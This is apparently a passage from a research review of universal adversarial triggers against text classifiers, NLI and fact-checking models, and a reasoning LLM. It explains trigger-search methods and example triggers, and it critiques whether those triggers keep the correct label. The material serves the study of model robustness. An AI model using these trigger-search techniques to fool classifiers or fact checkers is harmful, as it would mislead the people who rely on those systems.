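which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted pairs of neighbouring words in SNLI's hypotheses. "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in a contradiction. About a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, so the PMI is log(1 ÷ 1/3), or about 1.10, the highest value possible with three equally common labels. "In the" occurs 33,127 times, 42% of them in contradictions, which gives a PMI of only about 0.23.

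These patterns come from the way people wrote the hypotheses. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) explain in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that crowdworkers were given a photo caption and had to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Many took shortcuts when writing the false sentence, such as negating the caption or saying that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The word "cat" became a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. A simple classifier given only the hypotheses labelled 67% of them correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label.

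Wallace and colleagues ranked SNLI's words by PMI and found their triggers near the top. "Nobody" ranked highest for contradiction, and the other nine contradiction triggers they list were all above the 97th percentile. They then used high-PMI words as triggers without searching. "No", "tv" and "naked" cut DA's accuracy on entailment pairs to 2.26%, 1.45% and 3.77%, respectively.

But a word can have a high PMI with a label either by accident or because of its meaning. "Tv" isn't a negation, so a model that predicts "contradiction" whenever it appears has learned an accident of the data. "Nobody" often makes a hypothesis false because of its meaning. Román Jaimes gives the example of the hypothesis "Nobody is in a pool", which contradicts the premise "A boy in a large pool". Gururangan and colleagues also stress that these patterns don't make any individual example wrong. Neither PMI nor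 the gradient distinguishes the two kinds of word, so a search for words that push a model towards a label will also find words that make the label correct. This happens in fact checking too, where 8 of the 18 top triggers found by Atanasova and colleagues were negations.

But PMI doesn't explain every trigger. Li, Liu and colleagues tested the five highest-PMI words on film reviews. Each word fooled a convolutional network on 10% to 50% of the reviews, but none ever fooled a network based on self-attention, which represents each word using all the others. Triggers from the gradient search did fool their self-attention networks, on 16% to 100% of the reviews, depending on the embeddings.

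### Why contradictions seldom become entailments

Triggers lowered accuracy much less on contradiction pairs. The five best words lowered ESIM's accuracy on them by an average of 8 points, compared with 89 points on entailment pairs, and most of the new errors were neutral labels. With "joyously" in front, DA labelled 29.04% of the contradictions neutral and only 0.03% entailment. Arockiaraj and colleagues aimed specifically for the entailment label and lowered accuracy only from 79.5% to 66.1%.

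Wallace and colleagues suspect that this is because models judge entailment partly by how many words the hypothesis shares with the premise. There is some basis for this in SNLI, where Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested models for this habit using hypotheses whose words all appear in the premise. *SesameBERT* (2019) reports that BERT did poorly on their test although it did well on ordinary NLI data. A model with this habit might judge that "The dog chased the cat" entails "The cat chased the dog".

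An attacker can't exploit word overlap between the premise and hypothesis with a fixed trigger. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", adding "field" to the hypothesis increases the number of shared words, but it doesn't if the premise is about a guitarist. The attacker would have to choose the word separately for each premise, which would make it a single-input attack.

Verma and Agarwal offer another explanation. They tested triggers found on ESIM against ELECTRA, a newer model similar to BERT. Accuracy fell from 90.2% to 25.8% on entailment pairs but only from 91.1% to 83.6% on contradictions. They argue that contradictions already contain many words that signal their label, which keep the model's answer correct whatever trigger is added in front. By their count, the five words most closely tied to each label occur 312 times for contradiction, 128 for neutral and 57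 for entailment. They didn't compare contradictions with and without such words, so this remains a guess, but it is compatible with the explanation based on overlap.

A hypothesis that contradicts its premise still contradicts it if another claim is added. In one of Verma and Agarwal's examples, the premise describes a person standing outside a cracked wall and the hypothesis has the person falling through the ionosphere. Saying that the person falls "anxiously" doesn't make this any less false, but the model changed its prediction to neutral. Negating the hypothesis with a phrase like "it is false that" could remove the contradiction, but then entailment would be the right answer. With entailment pairs, an added claim can make neutral the right answer. So the 13-point drop that "joyously" caused in ESIM's accuracy on contradictions is probably better evidence of real mistakes than the 89-point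 drop that "nobody" caused on entailment pairs.

Some fixed additions never change the correct label. For example, McCoy and colleagues mention an earlier study in which Naik and colleagues added "and true is true" to the end of hypotheses, which reduces their overlap with the premise.

### Reading comprehension

Triggers for reading comprehension are much less likely to change the correct answer. Wallace and colleagues put a short sequence of words in front of each SQuAD paragraph. The sequence contained an answer they had chosen in advance, such as "new york" for all questions beginning with "where", and the search optimised only the words around that answer. They counted the attack as a success only if the system gave exactly the chosen answer.

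The "where" trigger succeeded on 46.7% of questions, compared with 16.9% for "new york" alone. For "when" questions and the answer "january 2014", the figures were 44.0% and 28.6%. The surrounding words weren't specific to the planted answer, since replacing "new york" with "los angeles" raised the success rate to 49.2%. The system seems to have selected text of the right type with the right sort of words around it. When Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its first word, such as "where?", the triggers for "who", "when" and "where" succeeded every time.

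The original paragraph still contains its answer, and the trigger is too garbled to read as a competing answer, so a system that answers "New York" is wrong unless that was already the correct answer. Jia and Liang also left the paragraph intact, but they added a separate distractor for each question, while Wallace and colleagues used one for a whole class of questions. Wallace and colleagues don't report a human test here either, but there is less need for one than in NLI, where the trigger becomes part of the claim the model has to judge.

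### Retraining on triggers

Adversarial training is risky with triggers like "nobody" because they may change the correct label. Verma and Agarwal retrained ELECTRA on 6,000 pairs, half of them with triggers, and kept the original labels. Accuracy on entailment pairs with triggers rose from 25.8% to 90.1%, while accuracy on ordinary entailment pairs fell from 90.2% to 88.9%.

This apparent defence may only mean that the model has learned to ignore "nobody", which would be harmful in a sentence like "Nobody is buying food". Accuracy on ordinary contradictions stayed at about 91%, but so few of them contain "nobody" that ignoring the word would barely lower it.

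Román Jaimes avoids it by changing the premise and keeping the hypothesis. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", for example, a language model rewrites the premise so that the boys are jumping on a trampoline inside, which changes the correct label from entailment to contradiction. The training data contains both versions with their correct labels. Words in the hypothesis that hinted at one label now occur equally often under both, so the model can't use them to tell the two labels apart. After this training, the model got both versions right in 81.0% of such pairs, up from 63.5%.

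### Other universal searches

*Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, by Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, used a slightly different search, which moved each trigger word's embedding along the gradient and then replaced it with the nearest real word. Wallace and colleagues tried a similar method and found that it took longer to settle on a trigger. In Behjati and colleagues' test on a four-topic news classifier, the single word "abandonware" cut accuracy from 93.4% to 49.7%, and five words cut it to about 25%, the level of guessing. Five random words lowered accuracy by only 5%.

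Most of the triggers were technical terms, such as "cypherpunk" and "virtualisation", and they pushed stories towards the science and technology label. Putting one such word in front of a football report doesn't make it a technology story, so the original label is probably still correct. Ten of them, including "exobiology" and "astrobiology", might make a reader doubt that label. Behjati and colleagues define an adversarial example as one that people still put in the original class, but they don't report testing this with people.

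Gao and Oates avoided choosing words during the search. They looked for the shift δ that maximises

average over x of L(y, f(x + δ)), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where y is the correct label, x + δ means adding δ to every token's embedding, and ε limits its size. The search starts at zero, takes a step along the gradient for each batch and shrinks δ whenever it exceeds the limit. Besides the sentiment classifier, it reduced a paraphrase detector's accuracy from 88.2% to 74.8%. Some of the readable sentences they made from such shifts exposed real mistakes. For example, replacing the full stop in "terry delighted." with a semicolon made the model call this fragment acceptable English.

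An attacker can run the search without real texts. Singla and colleagues used the model to generate substitutes, starting from "the the the" and changing words until the model was highly confident in a label. For positive reviews, this produced strings such as "energizes energizes captivated". They then ran the trigger search on a few hundred of these strings. The triggers were about as damaging as those found with real data, and for SNLI both searches found "nobody". Li, Liu and colleagues needed only one real or handwritten example, which they varied by adding random noise to its embeddings.

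Singla and colleagues also used words from one label's artificial texts directly as triggers for another label. They left film reviews out of this test because such words are "bound to change sentiment scores". But they considered the words harmless in NLI, which is hard to accept for a word like "nobody".

*Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (Xu, Broda and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to a model that warns consumers about unfair clauses in the terms of service of online platforms. A company might want the model to miss such clauses. Inserting eight tokens in the middle of each unfair clause reduced the detection rate from 80.1% to 16.9%. The trigger included the words "another opponent shall testify unless", which mean nothing in most contracts, although "unless" can matter a great deal in a legal text. Inserting eight common words from fair clauses in the training data, including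 "payment" and "license", reduced the rate to about 60% and required no access to the model.

They then showed 19 people groups of four sentences and asked them to pick the altered one. Triggers without word fragments or special symbols were harder to spot. This tested naturalness, and the participants did not judge whether an altered clause was still unfair. In one example, the words "may vote against" interrupt a sentence in which Pinterest denies liability for certain damages. The denial remains, so the clause is probably as unfair as before, but a lawyer would have to check the other altered clauses.

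## Universal triggers that keep the correct answer: the fact-checking experiment

When Atanasova and colleagues searched for one-word triggers against a fact-checking model, 8 of the 18 strongest were negations such as "nothing" and "neither". Adding a negation can change a claim's meaning, so many of the model's new answers were probably correct. The researchers therefore added a second goal to the search, keeping the claim's meaning, and used the resulting triggers to write complete claims.

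### What the ordinary search found

The target was a RoBERTa model trained on FEVER to label claims as SUPPORTS, REFUTES or NOT ENOUGH INFO (NEI). It received the evidence along with each claim, so the experiment tested the verdict but not the search for evidence in Wikipedia.

Three labels allow six ways to turn one label into another. For each direction, Atanasova and colleagues ran Wallace and colleagues' gradient search on FEVER's validation claims and kept the ten best triggers. Each trigger was a single word placed in front of the claim, because longer ones would have been harder to work into a grammatical sentence later.

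They measured the damage with the F1 score, which combines how often the model is right when it assigns a label and what share of the claims with that label it finds. A perfect score is 1. Without triggers, the model averaged 0.866, and it scored 0.938 on supported claims.

The 18 triggers are the top three for each direction. "Nothing" cut the score on supported claims to 0.017, and "neither" cut it to 0.047. The strongest trigger, "only", cut it to 0.014. "Only" isn't among the eight triggers counted as negations, but it can make a true claim false, as with a claim about the Nobel Prize that Marie Curie shared. Including "only" and its capitalised form, 10 of the 18 triggers could easily change the right answer.

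The scores don't show which wrong label the model chose. "Nothing" is among the best triggers both for turning NEI into REFUTES and for turning it into SUPPORTS, with a score of 0.638 in both lists. The score falls whenever the model stops predicting the correct label, so a word can rank high as a trigger for one wrong label even if it makes the model predict the other.

### The added objective

The new search uses a second model, trained on semantic textual similarity (STS), to score how close the altered claim is to the original. For each candidate word w, it computes

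score(w) = (e_w − e_a) · ∇L + (o_w − o_a) · ∇L′

and looks for the word with the lowest score. Here a is the current trigger word. The first term is the score from the ordinary trigger search, with the fact checker's embeddings e_w and e_a and its loss L for the label the attacker wants. The lower this term is, the more the new word should push the fact checker towards that label.

The second term does the same for the STS model. L′ is low when that model gives the original and altered claims the top similarity score of 5. Here o_w and o_a are the STS model's embeddings of the two words. A word that reduces the similarity makes this term larger, so it is less likely to be chosen.

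Atanasova and colleagues scaled both losses to between 0 and 1, then gave the fact checker's loss a weight of 0.6 and the similarity loss a weight of 0.4. With equal weights, the search tended to keep the token it started from. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Candidate | Change in L | Change in L′ | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | −0.9 | +1.0 | −0.54 + 0.40 = −0.14 |
| already | −0.4 | +0.1 | −0.24 + 0.04 = −0.20 |
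| never | −1.2 | +1.0 | −0.72 + 0.40 = −0.32 |

The ordinary search would rank "nothing" above "already", while the joint search ranks "already" higher. But the joint search ranks "never" above both, although it changes the meaning as much as "nothing" does. The similarity term penalizes a change of meaning but doesn't rule it out, so the search can still choose a word that changes the meaning if it fools the model badly enough.

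The paper's abstract instead describes the second model as an NLI model with an entailment loss. That loss would come closer to preserving the label, since adding "never" usually breaks entailment. However, the method section describes an STS model, and the results report STS scores.

The joint search is also slower. It took about 169 minutes on average, compared with 29 for the ordinary one.

### Weaker triggers, closer meanings

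The similarity term removed most of the damage that the triggers did to F1. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the ten best triggers for each direction. The share of damage left is the fall in F1 with the similarity term divided by the fall without it.

| Direction | No trigger | Ordinary search | Joint search | Damage left | Similarity, ordinary | Similarity, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
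| SUPPORTS to REFUTES | 0.938 | 0.060 | 0.702 | 27% | 4.270 | 4.629 |
| SUPPORTS to NEI | 0.938 | 0.611 | 0.717 | 68% | 4.502 | 4.722 |
| REFUTES to SUPPORTS | 0.846 | 0.749 | 0.778 | 70% | 4.738 | 4.814 |
| REFUTES to NEI | 0.846 | 0.715 | 0.779 | 51% | 4.795 | 4.855 |
| NEI to REFUTES | 0.817 | 0.685 | 0.780 | 28% | 4.378 | 4.894 |
| NEI to SUPPORTS | 0.817 | 0.793 | 0.821 | none | 4.832 | 4.800 |
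| Average | 0.866 | 0.602 | 0.763 | 39% | 4.586 | 4.786 |

The ordinary triggers lowered the average F1 by 0.264 and the joint ones by 0.103. The difference was largest for turning SUPPORTS into REFUTES, where the ordinary triggers lowered F1 by 0.878 and the joint ones by 0.236. Two of the three best ordinary triggers in that direction were the negations "nothing" and "nobody". The joint triggers did not lower F1 for turning NEI into SUPPORTS.

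The joint triggers lowered similarity less than the ordinary ones in five of the six directions. Without a trigger, the STS model gave an average score of 5.139, slightly above the nominal maximum of 5. The ordinary triggers lowered this average by 0.553 and the joint ones by 0.353, so the joint objective removed 61% of the damage but only 36% of the loss in similarity.

A single trigger can also account for most of the average effect of ten triggers. The next table lists the three best words for each direction with their F1 scores.

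| Direction | Ordinary search | Joint search |
|---|---|---|
| SUPPORTS to REFUTES | only (0.014), nothing (0.017), nobody (0.036) | never (0.048), every (0.637), didn (0.719) |
| SUPPORTS to NEI | neither (0.047), none (0.071), Neither (0.155) | always (0.299), every (0.637), investors (0.696) |
| REFUTES to SUPPORTS | some (0.687), Sometimes (0.724), Some (0.743) | over (0.761), about (0.765), her (0.774) |
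| REFUTES to NEI | recommended (0.658), Recommend (0.686), Supported (0.710) | top (0.757), also (0.770), when (0.776) |
| NEI to REFUTES | Only (0.624), nothing (0.638), nobody (0.678) | only (0.562), there (0.764), just (0.786) |
| NEI to SUPPORTS | nothing (0.638), existed (0.800), area (0.808) | of (0.802), is (0.815), A (0.818) |

According to the paper's main text, only one of the 18 joint triggers is a negation, but according to its appendix, two are. The appendix probably also counts "didn", a fragment of "didn't". The negation in both counts is "never", which cuts the score on supported claims to 0.048, nearly as low as "nobody" does. The other nine joint triggers for turning SUPPORTS into REFUTES lower the score to about 0.775 on average, a drop of 0.163. That is about 19% of the drop caused by the ordinary triggers, compared with 27% when "never" is included.

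"Always" has a similar effect in the next direction. It makes a claim stronger, so evidence that supports the original may neither support nor refute the new version, which makes NEI the right answer. "Every" can do the same. Words like "investors", "over" and "also" are much less likely to change the right answer, but they lower the score only to about 0.70–0.77.

The joint search found a stronger trigger for turning NEI into REFUTES than the ordinary search did. Its trigger, "only", scored 0.562, while the ordinary search's best scored 0.624 (lower is stronger). Adding a second goal shouldn't improve a search's result on the first, so the ordinary search must have missed this word, possibly because the two searches started from different tokens.

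### Similarity in place of the label

The goal is to preserve the label, but the search tries to preserve semantic similarity because that can be computed automatically. In this experiment, similarity scores often failed to show whether a trigger preserved the label. "Only" can make a true claim false, yet it had a similarity score of 4.628 when added to supported claims, almost exactly the average for the improved search's joint triggers in the same direction. "Didn" scored 4.986, one of the highest scores in the lists.

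STS can also be too strict. Wright, one of the paper's three authors, points out in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* that two sentences get a high score only if their entire meaning matches. But a claim can lose a detail and keep its label. For example, evidence that Cyprus is a major tourist destination in the Mediterranean supports the claim whether or not the claim includes "in the Mediterranean".

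Atanasova and colleagues don't report having people relabel the claims with triggers in front, so we know how often the model departed from the original label but not how often that label was still correct. The fall from 0.866 to 0.763 is therefore an upper limit on the drop these triggers caused through real mistakes. The true drop is probably smaller, because words like "never" and "always" can change which label is correct.

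### Writing new claims around the triggers

Adding a trigger word to the front of a claim still makes an odd sentence, and the similarity term didn't help. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, averaged 11.92 for unaltered claims, 12.96 with the ordinary triggers and 12.97 with the joint ones.

The second stage therefore uses GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to write new claims that contain a trigger. It works as follows:

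1. Train GPT-2 on FEVER with inputs made of five words, the evidence and the claim. One of the five words comes from the real claim and the other four are random, so the model learns to pick a word that fits. Each of the three labels has its own GPT-2 model.
2. Give the model five triggers and a piece of evidence, and let it write a claim.
3. Discard claims that contain none of the triggers.
4. Discard claims whose label is wrong according to an NLI model trained on SNLI, the collection based on photo captions.

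GPT-2 generated the claim "Romani have moved to the Americas during the 19th century" from the evidence "Since the 19th century, some Romani have also migrated to the Americas" and five triggers including "during". The claim is labelled SUPPORTS, but the fact checker misclassified it. Other examples are less convincing. One claim, labelled REFUTES, is that Uganda "is against the African Great Lakes region", which hardly means anything. Another is that the creator of a television sitcom never had the chance to work in television. It is labelled NEI, although creating a sitcom would seem to refute it.

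Atanasova and colleagues produced 156 claims with triggers from each search, 312 in all, aiming for 52 claims per label in each set. Two people rated each claim's quality from 1 to 5 and gave it a label, and a third person chose the label when they disagreed on it.

| Correct label | Claims, ordinary | F1, ordinary | Quality, ordinary | Claims, joint | F1, joint | Quality, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
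| SUPPORTS | 39 | 0.486 | 4.79 | 67 | 0.617 | 4.77 |
| REFUTES | 32 | 0.494 | 4.70 | 28 | 0.642 | 4.68 |
| NEI | 85 | 0.621 | 3.98 | 61 | 0.647 | 4.44 |
| All | 156 | 0.534 | 4.33 | 156 | 0.635 | 4.63 |

The F1 scores measure the fact checker's performance. The quality ratings are high. The joint triggers improved them for NEI claims, but the ratings for the other two labels are almost the same in both sets.

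The paper reports that the fact checker's performance on the joint set fell by 23.8%, but in its table the score falls from 0.866 to 0.635, which is 23.1 points, or 26.7% of the original score. Atanasova (2022) gives the correct figure of 23.1 points in the summary of her thesis, *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text*, but the chapter that reprints the paper still has 23.8%. The 38.4% reported for the other set is correct to within rounding.

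### Did the new claims have the intended labels?

The claims often didn't have the intended label. When Atanasova and colleagues compared the intended labels with the human ones, the F1 was 0.589 over all 312 claims, 0.566 for the ordinary set and 0.607 for the joint set. The counts in the table appear to follow the human labels. The joint set has only 28 refuted claims instead of 52, so at least 24 of its 156 claims (15%) received a label other than the intended one. For the ordinary set, the minimum is 33 (21%).

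The filter meant to ensure correct labels was not very reliable. On the joint set, the predictions of the fact checker under attack matched the human labels slightly better (F1 of 0.635) than the intended labels did. The filter may have performed poorly because it was an NLI model trained on photo captions, while the claims covered topics such as Nobel Prizes and the KGB.

The human labels are uncertain too. Before the third person stepped in, agreement on the label was only 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so some of the fact checker's errors may be cases on which reasonable readers disagree.

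The paper reports no control for the effect of the triggers, which is a larger gap in the evidence. Claims written by GPT-2 may be harder to classify than FEVER's own claims even without the triggers. A fair test would have the same models write claims from the same evidence with random words in place of triggers. In the first stage, the triggers worked at the front of a claim, but GPT-2 can put them anywhere. "Cyprus is a major tourist destination" contains the trigger "major", but so does the evidence, and it isn't clear that the word caused the error.

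The two sets allow a partial comparison, because GPT-2 wrote both and only the triggers came from different searches. The fact checker scored 0.10 lower on the claims produced with ordinary triggers, so the choice of trigger words may matter. But both sets are small, and if the scores were simple percentages of correct answers, the margin of error on this difference would be about 11 points. The mix of labels also differs between the sets.

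### Are these claims still a universal attack?

In the first stage, the attack is universal in the usual sense because the same word goes in front of every claim. In the second stage, GPT-2 writes a new claim for each piece of evidence and chooses which of five triggers to use, so only the set of triggers is shared across inputs. Each new claim is written to fit a label chosen in advance, and there is no original claim whose meaning it could preserve.

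A fixed procedure is not a universal attack if it writes a different sentence for each input. The fact-checking procedure takes any evidence and returns a claim, but TextFooler likewise takes any text and returns an altered one, and it is a single-input attack. If such procedures counted as universal, there would be no distinction between universal and single-input attacks.

The generated claims keep one practical advantage of universal attacks, which is that all the searching against the target happens in advance. TextFooler has to query its target many times for each text, while GPT-2 generates claims without querying the fact checker. An attacker could therefore produce claims in bulk with little effort, though somebody would still have to check the labels.

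Coverage is harder to assess. For the one-word triggers, the F1 scores give a rough idea of how often the model's answer changed. For the generated claims, Atanasova and colleagues don't report how many attempts the filters rejected, so we can't tell what share of the evidence yields a usable claim, let alone one that the model misclassifies.

### Compared with claims selected by people

Atanasova and colleagues also ran their fact checker on adversarial claims from the FEVER 2.0 contest. They report F1 scores of 0.600 on their own claims and 0.644 on the contest's, but then write that the contest's claims caused the larger drop. One of these statements must be wrong. If the scores are in the wrong order, the contest's claims were slightly harder than their own, and otherwise they were slightly easier.

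Claims with similar scores can expose different weaknesses. The contest entrants often made claims that require more reasoning. Thorne and colleagues describe one team that replaced "in 2001" with "4 years before 2005". A model can fail on such a claim because it can't do the arithmetic, rather than because a particular word misleads it.

The new method often gets the label wrong, which weakens its main claimed advantage, that it's automatic. People selected the contest's claims for correct labels and grammar. The winning team, TMLab, also generated claims with a modified GPT-2, but had people label them and added the evidence by hand. The organisers then checked the claims again. The trigger claims would need similar checking before anyone could use them as a reliable test. The paper also doesn't calculate their potency, the contest's measure that discounts incorrect examples.

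### Later use of the method

Later work has mostly described the method or borrowed its measures. The theses of Atanasova and Wright both reprint the paper without new experiments. In the survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) adopt the paper's perplexity, similarity and human quality ratings as ways to assess adversarial claims. They agree that an attack should reduce accuracy while preserving fluency and the correct label.

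The survey also says that the attack keeps claims grammatical and coherent, and that it works especially well for turning SUPPORTS into REFUTES, but these statements are true of different versions of the attack. The grammatical claims come from GPT-2, while the fall from 0.938 to 0.060 comes from single words added without the similarity term. With that term, turning SUPPORTS into REFUTES causes barely more damage than turning SUPPORTS into NEI, and much of that damage comes from the word "never".

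Lavrinovics's *Comparative Study of NLP Adversarial Attack Frameworks* tested TextFooler and triggers from the original search on a smaller model trained on FEVER. Both attacks made the model nearly unusable, but the study did not test the joint objective. Arockiaraj and colleagues added a second term to the search, but it rewards fluent triggers rather than similar meanings. For positive film reviews, their search produced "irredeemably disgusting garbage", which reads naturally but gives the reader a good reason to change the label.

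## Universal triggers that read naturally

People and simple filters can easily spot a trigger like "zoning tapping fiennes". Its words have an average frequency of 14 in the film-review data, compared with about 6,700 for the words of ordinary reviews. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) looked for triggers that are harder to notice because they read like ordinary English.

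### Searching through a text generator

Song and colleagues use a generator that turns a list of random numbers, called a noise vector, into a phrase. They search for numbers that produce a damaging phrase instead of choosing the trigger's words directly. The generator learned from a large collection of ordinary text, so most of its phrases are fairly readable.

The search works as follows:

1. Draw a random noise vector n₀ and let the generator turn it into a trigger t.
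2. Put t in front of a sample of texts that share a correct label y.
3. Compute how the classifier's loss would change if each number in the noise vector changed slightly.
4. Move the vector in the direction that raises the loss, but keep it within a fixed distance of n₀.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 1,000 steps, with a new trigger each time.
6. Run the whole search from 256 random starting points and rank the resulting triggers.

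Steps 3 and 4 use the update rule

nₖ₊₁ = Π[ nₖ + η ∇L(f(tₖ + x), y) ],

where f is the classifier, L is its loss for the correct label, ∇L is the gradient with respect to the noise vector, and η is the step size. The projection Π enforces the distance limit ε, which Song and colleagues set to 10. If a step ends at a distance of 25 from n₀, Π pulls the vector back along a straight line to a distance of 10. Without this limit, the search could reach noise vectors unlike any the generator saw in training, which tend to produce garbled text. If the limit is too tight, the search has few phrases to choose from.

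The final ranking uses the score

m₁ + 0.05 × m₂,

where m₁ is the classifier's accuracy with the trigger in place and m₂ is the trigger's average loss per token under GPT-2. Lower is better for both. One unit of GPT-2 loss counts as much as five percentage points of accuracy.

This ranking made the triggers much more fluent and only slightly less damaging. On negative reviews, the trigger chosen by accuracy alone cut the classifier's accuracy to 7.68% and had a GPT-2 loss of 8.88, for a score of 0.52. The trigger that Song and colleagues chose cut accuracy to 8.55% but had a loss of only 6.65, for a score of 0.42. Among the 256 candidates for these reviews, fluency and damage were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.08. But all the candidates came from the same generator, so this doesn't show that an attacker can make triggers fluent without weakening them.

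### Slightly weaker, but more natural

Song and colleagues used the same data and classifiers to compare their triggers with those found by Wallace and colleagues' search. They also tried 256 random phrases from the generator and kept the most damaging one. The table shows the classifier's accuracy with eight-word triggers.

| Texts | Song and colleagues' trigger | No trigger | Song and colleagues | Best random phrase | Earlier search |
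|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | the accident forced the empty windows shut down | 89.00% | 26.95% | 43.23% | 15.51% |
| Negative reviews | will deliver a deeply affected children from parents | 82.57% | 8.55% | 39.69% | 2.85% |
| NLI, entailment | some black women taking the photo last month | 89.76% | 0.00% | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| NLI, neutral | the man drowned in hospital and died in | 86.52% | 3.26% | 8.01% | 0.00% |
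| NLI, contradiction | they are helping for training achievement for a | 79.83% | 26.78% | 42.79% | 23.02% |

The natural triggers were weaker in every row except entailment, where both methods reduced accuracy to zero. They also transferred to other models. Triggers found on an older type of network lowered BERT's accuracy by about 14 points on positive reviews and 51 points on negative ones.

Song and colleagues measured naturalness by showing people 675 texts, a third of them unaltered, and collecting five judgements of each. Raters called texts with the new triggers natural 44.27% of the time, compared with 22.84% for the earlier method and 83.11% for real text. When raters compared a new trigger with an earlier one, without the text that followed, they favoured the new one 77.78% of the time.

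Two online grammar checkers also found fewer errors in the new triggers, but this evidence is weak. For film reviews, one checker reported errors in 12.50% of the words, compared with 15.63% for the earlier method. Each method's triggers totalled only 32 words (three, five and eight words for each of two labels), so these rates correspond to four errors and five errors.

### What the phrase adds to the text

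Song and colleagues asked raters how natural the texts were but don't report asking them for the correct label, so the study didn't measure label preservation.

For film reviews, the triggers probably left the correct label unchanged in most cases. Song and colleagues excluded the same list of sentiment words as Wallace and colleagues, and a remark about an accident and some windows isn't an opinion of the film. Song and colleagues' three-word trigger "combined energy efficiency" is hard to read as praise, yet it cut accuracy on negative reviews to 19.96%. Wallace and colleagues' earlier method produced "vividly riveting soar", which cut accuracy further, to 9.10%, but "riveting" is a compliment that the list evidently missed. Part of the earlier method's advantage may therefore come from words that make a positive label more reasonable.

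NLI is different because the trigger becomes part of the hypothesis. Suppose the premise is that a man is playing a guitar on stage and the hypothesis is "the man is famous", so the right label is neutral. The trigger changes the hypothesis to "the man drowned in hospital and died in the man is famous". A reader can easily understand the first part, which says the man is dead. If that part counts, the hypothesis contradicts the premise and "contradiction" is the right label, though a reader who ignores it would still say neutral. The paper reports the model's accuracy but not which wrong labels it predicted, so we can't tell how often its answers were defensible.

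The problem is worse for entailment, because the premise must entail the added claim too. Photo captions almost never mention anyone being jailed, so when "he was jailed" is added to a hypothesis, the premise almost never still entails it. This trigger cut accuracy on entailment pairs to 0.06%. Its coverage is so wide partly because it makes the original label wrong for nearly every pair. That would also explain why random phrases did almost as well as the gradient search on these pairs, although they were much weaker on film reviews.

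Fluency can even reduce the chance of the original label still being correct. A reader may dismiss a stray word like "championship" as a typing error, but "a man stabbed his son" is a complete claim, which the reader may take as part of the text's meaning.

As with the one-word triggers, the contradiction pairs are the best evidence of real mistakes in NLI. The eight-word trigger lowered accuracy on these pairs by 53 points. It adds little information except that some people are helping, so most of the new errors are probably real.

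A fluent universal trigger can leave the correct answer to a task unchanged if the added sentence is irrelevant to that answer. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for such sentences to add to mathematics problems. One was the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, which doesn't affect the probability of getting ten heads in twelve coin tosses.

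Finding these triggers required people to check the meaning of the altered problems. A language model first added distracting text to each problem, then revised any addition that an automatic check flagged for changing the question. Human readers found that only 60% of the altered problems that appeared to fool the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 kept their original meaning. R1 was wrong on about 80% of the problems that kept their meaning, so roughly half of the apparent successes were valid. Rajeev and colleagues then picked three sentences that didn't depend on the problem.

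These sentences had much lower coverage than the triggers for classifiers. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, counting a problem as a failure if any of the three sentences worked. The cat sentence alone didn't raise R1's error rate in the paper's results table, although according to the abstract it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

### Penalising improbable phrases

Arockiaraj and colleagues kept the original word-by-word search and added two tests of fluency. The first is a filter on parts of speech, which allows only three-word patterns that are common in English, such as adverb, adjective, noun or pronoun, verb, pronoun. The second is a penalty for perplexity under GPT-2. The search looks for the trigger with the highest value of

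classifier loss − 0.00005 × perplexity + 5.

The constant 5 doesn't affect the ranking. The classifier loss ranges from about 0 to 5 and the perplexity from 0 to 100,000, so a perplexity of 10,000 lowers a trigger's score by 0.5, while a perplexity of 1,000 lowers it by only 0.05. The penalty therefore filters out the most garbled phrases but hardly distinguishes fairly fluent phrases from very fluent ones.

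These triggers cut accuracy from 0.91 to 0.04 on positive reviews and from 0.89 to 0.12 on negative ones. The search without the fluency tests had cut accuracy to 0.09 on both. The better result on positive reviews probably came from a more thorough search, which kept five partial triggers at a time.

The paper defines only one evaluation measure, accuracy. It reports no human ratings of naturalness and no test of whether the reviews kept their meaning or label. Its triggers for positive reviews include "irredeemably disgusting garbage", and those for negative reviews include "wondrously radiant vitality". Both follow an adverb-adjective-noun pattern, a convenient form for an opinion. Even the plain trigger "bad bad bad" cut accuracy on positive reviews to 0.38.

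Some of the classifier's answers also appear reasonable, judging by the reviews that "irredeemably disgusting garbage" failed to flip. Arockiaraj and colleagues suspect that these reviews were either overwhelmingly positive or moved from criticism to praise, as in one that calls a film frustrating "and still oddly likable". Strong praise might outweigh the insult for a human reader too.

The next table sorts four triggers for positive reviews by the two requirements. The entries are judgements based on reading the triggers, because none of the papers that introduced them reports asking people to relabel the reviews.

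| Trigger | Reads naturally | The review probably stays positive |
|---|---|---|
| zoning tapping fiennes | no | yes |
| the accident forced the empty windows shut down | mostly | yes |
| sucks lifeless lifeless | no | doubtful |
| irredeemably disgusting garbage | yes | doubtful |

Likewise, when Atanasova rewarded similar meaning in the fact-checking experiment, the triggers became no more fluent.

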